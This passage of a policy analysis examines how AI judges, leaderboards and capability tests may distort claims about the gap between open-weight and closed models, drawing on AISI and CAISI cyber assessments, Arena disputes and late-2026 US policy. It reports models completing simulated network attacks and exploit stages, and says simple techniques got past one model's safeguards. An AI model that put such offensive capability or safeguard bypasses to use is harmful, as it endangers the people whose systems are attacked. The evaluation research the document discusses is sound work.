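Companies can also influence their position in the human ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

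Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true rating, or about 20 Elo points if each private rating has a standard error of 10. This part of the advantage should disappear if the public rating uses only new votes, but any advantage from finding the version that best suits voters' taste would remain.

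Private testing could widen or narrow the measured gap. Google and OpenAI mainly offer closed models, but Meta, whose Llama 4 is open-weight, did the most private testing that the study found in any one month.

Unequal sampling more clearly favoured closed models. They received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI's models and 19.2% for Google's. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, and 8.9% to 41 models whose developers had released more than the weights. On some days, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Arena had also removed 205 of the 243 models without announcement, and 64% of those had public weights.

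Appearing in fewer comparisons makes a model's rating less certain but doesn't by itself make it too low. The study's main concern is that developers can train on the requests and votes they receive. In one experiment, a model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Arena data in its training was raised from zero to 70%. Removing models can also distort ratings, because the Bradley–Terry method relies on comparisons that link all the models to one another.

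LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. It also objects that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so its results are not evidence about human votes.

That last objection is partly right. Training on Arena data may have improved the model's ratings from GPT-4 Turbo more than its ratings from human voters. But Arena-Hard's ranking closely matched the human one when Li and colleagues tested it, and its requests come from Arena, so some of the gain would probably carry over to human votes. LMArena's point about its policy doesn't address the complaint that companies could choose which results to publish. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's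 authors work for Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models to Arena.

Arena has since changed some of its methods. LMArena explains that its current ranking code reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. Developers can still get a preliminary score shortly before releasing a model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of that score, and Arena removes it from the leaderboard if they miss the deadline.

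### Panels of judges

Researchers who can't afford human raters often use several AI judges instead of one. Verga and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), and Norman and colleagues credit the approach with lowering costs. On Arena-Hard, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a ranking slightly closer to the human one than either judge did alone. It also moved GPT models from 0.6 places too high to 0.4 places too low.

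However, a panel of closed judges spreads family preference across the closed models instead of removing it. Suppose each judge overrates its own family by five percentage points, about the size implied by Awuni and colleagues' 6.7-point lift. A single GPT judge widens the gap between GPT and DeepSeek by five points but doesn't affect the gap between Claude and DeepSeek. Averaging the verdicts of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges widens both gaps by about 1.7 points. Adding a DeepSeek judge gives all four families the same 1.25-point bonus, so the gaps between DeepSeek and the three closed families are no longer distorted. Kimi and Qwen would still be at a 1.25-point disadvantage.

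Panels are also less reliable than they seem if their members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the worse answer one time in five. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. If all three are wrong together in one comparison out of ten, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong 13% of the time. Adding judges doesn't correct shared errors. If those errors all favour closed models, for example because the judges all score the same style highly, the measured gap will be too wide, and the judges' agreement will make it look reliable. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that this problem could be growing.

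Some leaderboards bar a judge from scoring models in its own family. This prevents family preference but can create another distortion, because different judges then score different models. In Khan and colleagues' study, the Gemini judge rated description quality more generously than the GPT judge did. Averaging both judges puts Gemini ahead of GPT by about 0.11. If each judge scored only the other's model, GPT would get the more generous judge and Gemini's lead would shrink to 0.02. A leaderboard with this rule therefore needs to adjust for each judge's leniency.

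Current panels differ in which models they include. Artificial Analysis uses only closed judges for its pairwise comparisons. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, used Gemini together with Qwen and Kimi, whose developers are known mainly for open-weight models. Agreement with a human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so even a mixed panel needs a human check on each criterion.

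## What this means for policy claims about open-weight risk

Policy arguments about open-weight models rest on four kinds of claim, which need different evidence and leave different amounts of room for a judge's bias:

| Claim | What the evidence must show | How a judge could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability will be available for download within months | when closed and open-weight models reached the same level | only if a judge scored the tests |
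| An open-weight model is already dangerous | that the model passes a fixed threshold | by being too lenient or too strict with every model |
| An open-weight model helps too readily with harmful requests | how often the model complies | by misreading refusals, perhaps more often for some families |
| Open-weight models are as good as closed ones | similar results across many tasks | by favouring related models or a certain style |

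### How long defenders have

The UK's AI Security Institute treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders can use that model to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no safeguards. In July 2026, the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

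The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

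AISI counted tasks solved and attack steps completed. Neither count requires judging the quality of an answer, so a different judge could hardly have changed the estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This matters because a small error in a score can cause a large error in the lag. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so if a biased score had made GLM-5.2 look like the older model instead of the newer one, the estimated lag would have grown by about three months.

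Other errors are more likely. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly and overstates the lag. The estimate also depends on the best open-weight model it includes. On the network test, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

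Soon afterwards AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards flags for each stage the model reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags and GLM-5.2 24%. The second is the same 32-step network attack, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5.

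These scores don't appear to involve a judge either, but they are still inexact. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, almost three points lower. Evidently a change in the set-up, or chance, moved the score that much without a judge. The joint assessment doesn't convert Kimi K3's results into months, and it warns that the model's overall cyber score is less certain than others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

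AISI had also warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight developers would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. For at least one skill, Z.ai seems to have come close by the end of the summer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. They work for Anthropic, which at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and their head start lasted about five months. Epoch AI's broader set of cyber tests suggests a longer lag for GLM-5.3, of six to seven months.

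In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited the Anthropic result to argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The warning against relying on six months is reasonable, but a gap of five months instead of six is well within the spread of existing estimates and doesn't show that the gap has closed.

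How much an extra month of lag matters depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can write a patch in days, though its customers may take much longer to install it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that defending against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. If he is right, lags of four and seven months are both far too short for biology, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't change what governments should do.

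### Whether a model is dangerous in itself

For this reason some analysts would rather assess what a model can do than how far behind it is. An attacker only needs a model that can break into the target, even if better models exist. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models "in absolute terms" and says that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

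As a possible example, the House committees cite public reports that someone used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. At the time, DeepSeek's models were behind GLM-5.3 in cyber and even further behind the best closed models. It is hard to know how much the model contributed, or whether a skilled attacker would have succeeded without it.

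The Kimi K3 assessment also supports claims of this kind. The model completed the whole network attack without human help in one of ten attempts, so the two institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. A real attacker might not get that many, since the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

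An average score can hide whether a model passes a threshold. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench looks fairly close to the 38% that CAISI had measured for Claude Opus 4.8 and the 41% for GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3 earned all its flags at the earlier stages. It never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. (With only 41 flaws, zero successes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.) The last stage is therefore a better guide than the average to whether the model can take over a browser.

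Z.ai based its own release decision on GLM-5.3's absolute ability. In August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both sides of the debate can cite the episode, since Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to delay the release but not to cancel it.

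A lenient judge can measure the gap between two models correctly and still be wrong about whether either one meets a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has a pass mark of 5 out of 10, and that a closed model deserves 4.8 and an open-weight one 4.2. A judge that gives every model an extra point still reports the correct gap of 0.6, because the extra point cancels out in the subtraction, but it passes both models when neither should pass. Using an unrelated judge therefore doesn't prevent this error unless that judge also applies the right standard.

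Errors by AI judges matter more in biology than in hacking, because nobody can check a laboratory protocol by running it on a computer. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an AI judge that uses two grading models scores model-written protocols from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. A judge as lenient as those in *Do Before You Judge* could pass protocols that wouldn't work.

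AISI checked a few protocols directly by having people carry them out in a real laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible.

### How readily models help with harmful requests

Claims about safeguards depend on judges more directly. To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI sent it and other models 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking and a private set of sensitive biology questions. AI graders decided whether each answer fully complied. GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests. It answered the biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

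CAISI doesn't name its "model graders", so readers can't tell whether any of them was related to a model under test. It also doesn't report how often the graders agree with human experts.

Graders mark each answer as complying or not, but some answers are borderline, such as one that opens with a warning and then gives only general information. An OpenAI or Anthropic grader might count a cautious answer from its own family as a refusal and a similar answer in another style as compliance. American models would then look safer relative to GLM-5.2 than they are. If GLM-5.2 had learned to refuse in a closed model's style, it might get some of the same benefit. Yes-or-no grading doesn't rule out such errors, since Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed much of its own failed code.

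With 30 requests, each misread answer changes the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. The ratio between two models' rates is even more sensitive to misread answers when one of the rates is low. If a grader reports that an open-weight model complied 48% of the time and a closed model 4%, the open-weight model looks 12 times as compliant. But if the grader missed half of the closed model's compliant answers, the closed model's true rate is 8% and the ratio is six.

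Two of CAISI's other measures leave less to a grader's discretion. One counts the keywords in an answer that are relevant to the request, and by this measure too, GLM-5.2 gave more detail on biology than the American models did. The graders are therefore less likely to be the only cause of the difference, although a longer answer tends to contain more keywords. The biology test also doesn't assess accuracy, so a confident but useless answer counts as much as a correct one.

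The other measure records how long a model keeps working on an exploit before it refuses. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment. Judging these results takes little interpretation, so using a different grader probably wouldn't overturn the finding that current Chinese open-weight models will help with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious.

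Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but never got past those of protected Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so this result needs independent confirmation more than CAISI's does.

The compliance rate matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones because users who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes. CAISI's results therefore show only the minimum that a determined attacker could get. The rate is more informative about use of the unmodified model, and more useful to companies deciding whether to build a product on it. An error in a closed model's rate could do more harm, because its safeguards are meant to withstand attackers.

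CAISI could settle most of the doubt about its graders with little work. Testing seven models on the 30 hacking requests, with and without an attempt to get around the safeguards, produces 420 answers. A few experts could grade all of them without knowing which model wrote which, and CAISI could publish how often each of its graders agreed with the experts.

### Claims of general parity

The broadest claims are the most exposed to bias, because people often base them on leaderboards, overall impressions or a few convenient tests. In March, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) described the United States and China as each having several organisations near the frontier of AI capabilities. That description is vague enough to fit a model two months behind or one eight months behind.

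In July, Arena's voters ranked Kimi K3 level with or ahead of some of the best closed models, while the joint assessment found it far behind the best American models at hacking. Both results can be right, but anyone who used the Arena ranking to judge cyber risk would have badly overestimated the model's hacking ability. AI judges would not have caused that error, because Arena's rankings come from human votes.

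Claims of parity within cybersecurity can mislead too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, CAISI's harder tests gave a different picture:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
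|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% |

Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, so the firms may have been right about the work they tested. A company that wants help with investigations could reasonably choose GLM-5.2 on that evidence, but a government couldn't infer from the same evidence that attackers now have the equivalent of GPT-5.5.

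If a judge overrates closed models, the gap looks wider than it is, and defenders may plan for seven months when they have four. Officials may also conclude that export controls are working better than they are. If a judge or a voter rewards an open-weight model for its polished style, the gap looks too narrow. That can support restrictions on models that can't yet do much harm, hurting the researchers and businesses that depend on them. It can also support the claim that restrictions are pointless because everyone already has the same abilities.

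Which error is worse depends on the decision. A defender who expects a dangerous model too early spends money on patches sooner than necessary, but expecting it too late may leave them defenceless when it arrives. A developer who delays releasing weights can still release them later, but can't take them back once they are out. However, a law that restricts open-weight models may outlast the evidence that justified it, and the harm it does is harder to see than that of a cyberattack.

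### Who cites which figures

Those who want tougher action against Chinese models don't all rely on the same view of the gap. The House committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap and good enough that American carriers kept buying it until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. On this argument, the danger is that businesses will come to depend on Chinese models, which could happen even if the models trail by months, as long as businesses find them attractive. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running and penalising illicit distillation.

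Supporters of export controls can use a wide gap to argue their case. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that China's trouble making advanced chips leads to weaker models, and that the United States should exploit this advantage more fully. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month lag since 2023 when he called for decisive action in testimony to the same committee. The committee has also used a narrow gap in its 2025 report on DeepSeek, which put the American lead at about three months instead of the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

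Amodei says China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but can get within a few months of American models through distillation. He opposes a ban on open-weight models, because criminals and foreign spies would ignore a rule that applies to American businesses. Instead he wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

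The case for open release rests mostly on grounds other than the size of the gap. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, gives no figure for the gap. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data, and that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. Amodei agrees with much of this but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Arena, the company whose rankings often feature in claims of parity. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also lists Google and OpenAI, and says that Kimi K3's near-frontier performance prompted the campaign.

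Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's figure of four to seven months as a reason for the United States to develop safer open-weight models. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety criteria. He also cites a Stanford count of 59 significant American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025, which doesn't measure how good the models were. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) starts from CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than American ones. It proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, provided they agree to release open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

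| Source | What it supports | Evidence on the gap or the risk |
|---|---|---|
| House Homeland Security Committee | action against Chinese models | GLM-5.3 comparable to a closed model five months older |
| Mahmood | action against Chinese distillation | average lag of seven months |
| Anthropic | chip controls and mandatory testing | distillation can cut the lag to a few months |
| Hedlin | American open-weight models | cyber lag of four to seven months |
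| Manhattan Institute | scheduled American releases | weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models |
| Nvidia | open release | no gap figure |

The lags in this table are all between a few months and seven months, so the disagreement is mainly about questions that using a less biased judge wouldn't settle. Hedlin and the House committees disagree about whether open models help defenders or attackers more, whether American restrictions would affect attackers at all, and how much dependence on Chinese software matters. They would probably keep their positions if the true cyber lag were a month longer or shorter.

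Commercial interests also affect which evidence people emphasise. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model developers stand to gain from more scrutiny of open-weight models, and that critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells chips to people who want to run downloaded models.

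### What the US government had done by late 2026

The US government had not banned open-weight models by late 2026, and its most drastic intervention that year targeted closed ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government couldn't have caused the same shutdown of an open-weight model after its release, because the developer couldn't have switched off copies that people had already downloaded.

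Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme with a government review period and classified cyber benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order states it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't check how the agency scores them or whether it uses an AI judge.

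The resulting framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exclusion on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles and need different checks. But if a model's danger depends on its absolute ability, testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

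At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the list, and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had not listed any of these developers for distillation by mid-October.

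Zhou describes two narrower restrictions that Congress was considering at the time. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by listed Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. To enforce the ban on derived models, officials would have to establish a model's lineage, which is difficult when developers don't disclose their training data. Even the classifier in *Preference Leakage*, which had only three teachers to choose from, sometimes picked the wrong one.

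Other lawmakers preferred to promote alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made that appeal on 2 December, less than two weeks after the date on the House committees' report. The group based its case on benefits such as lower costs.
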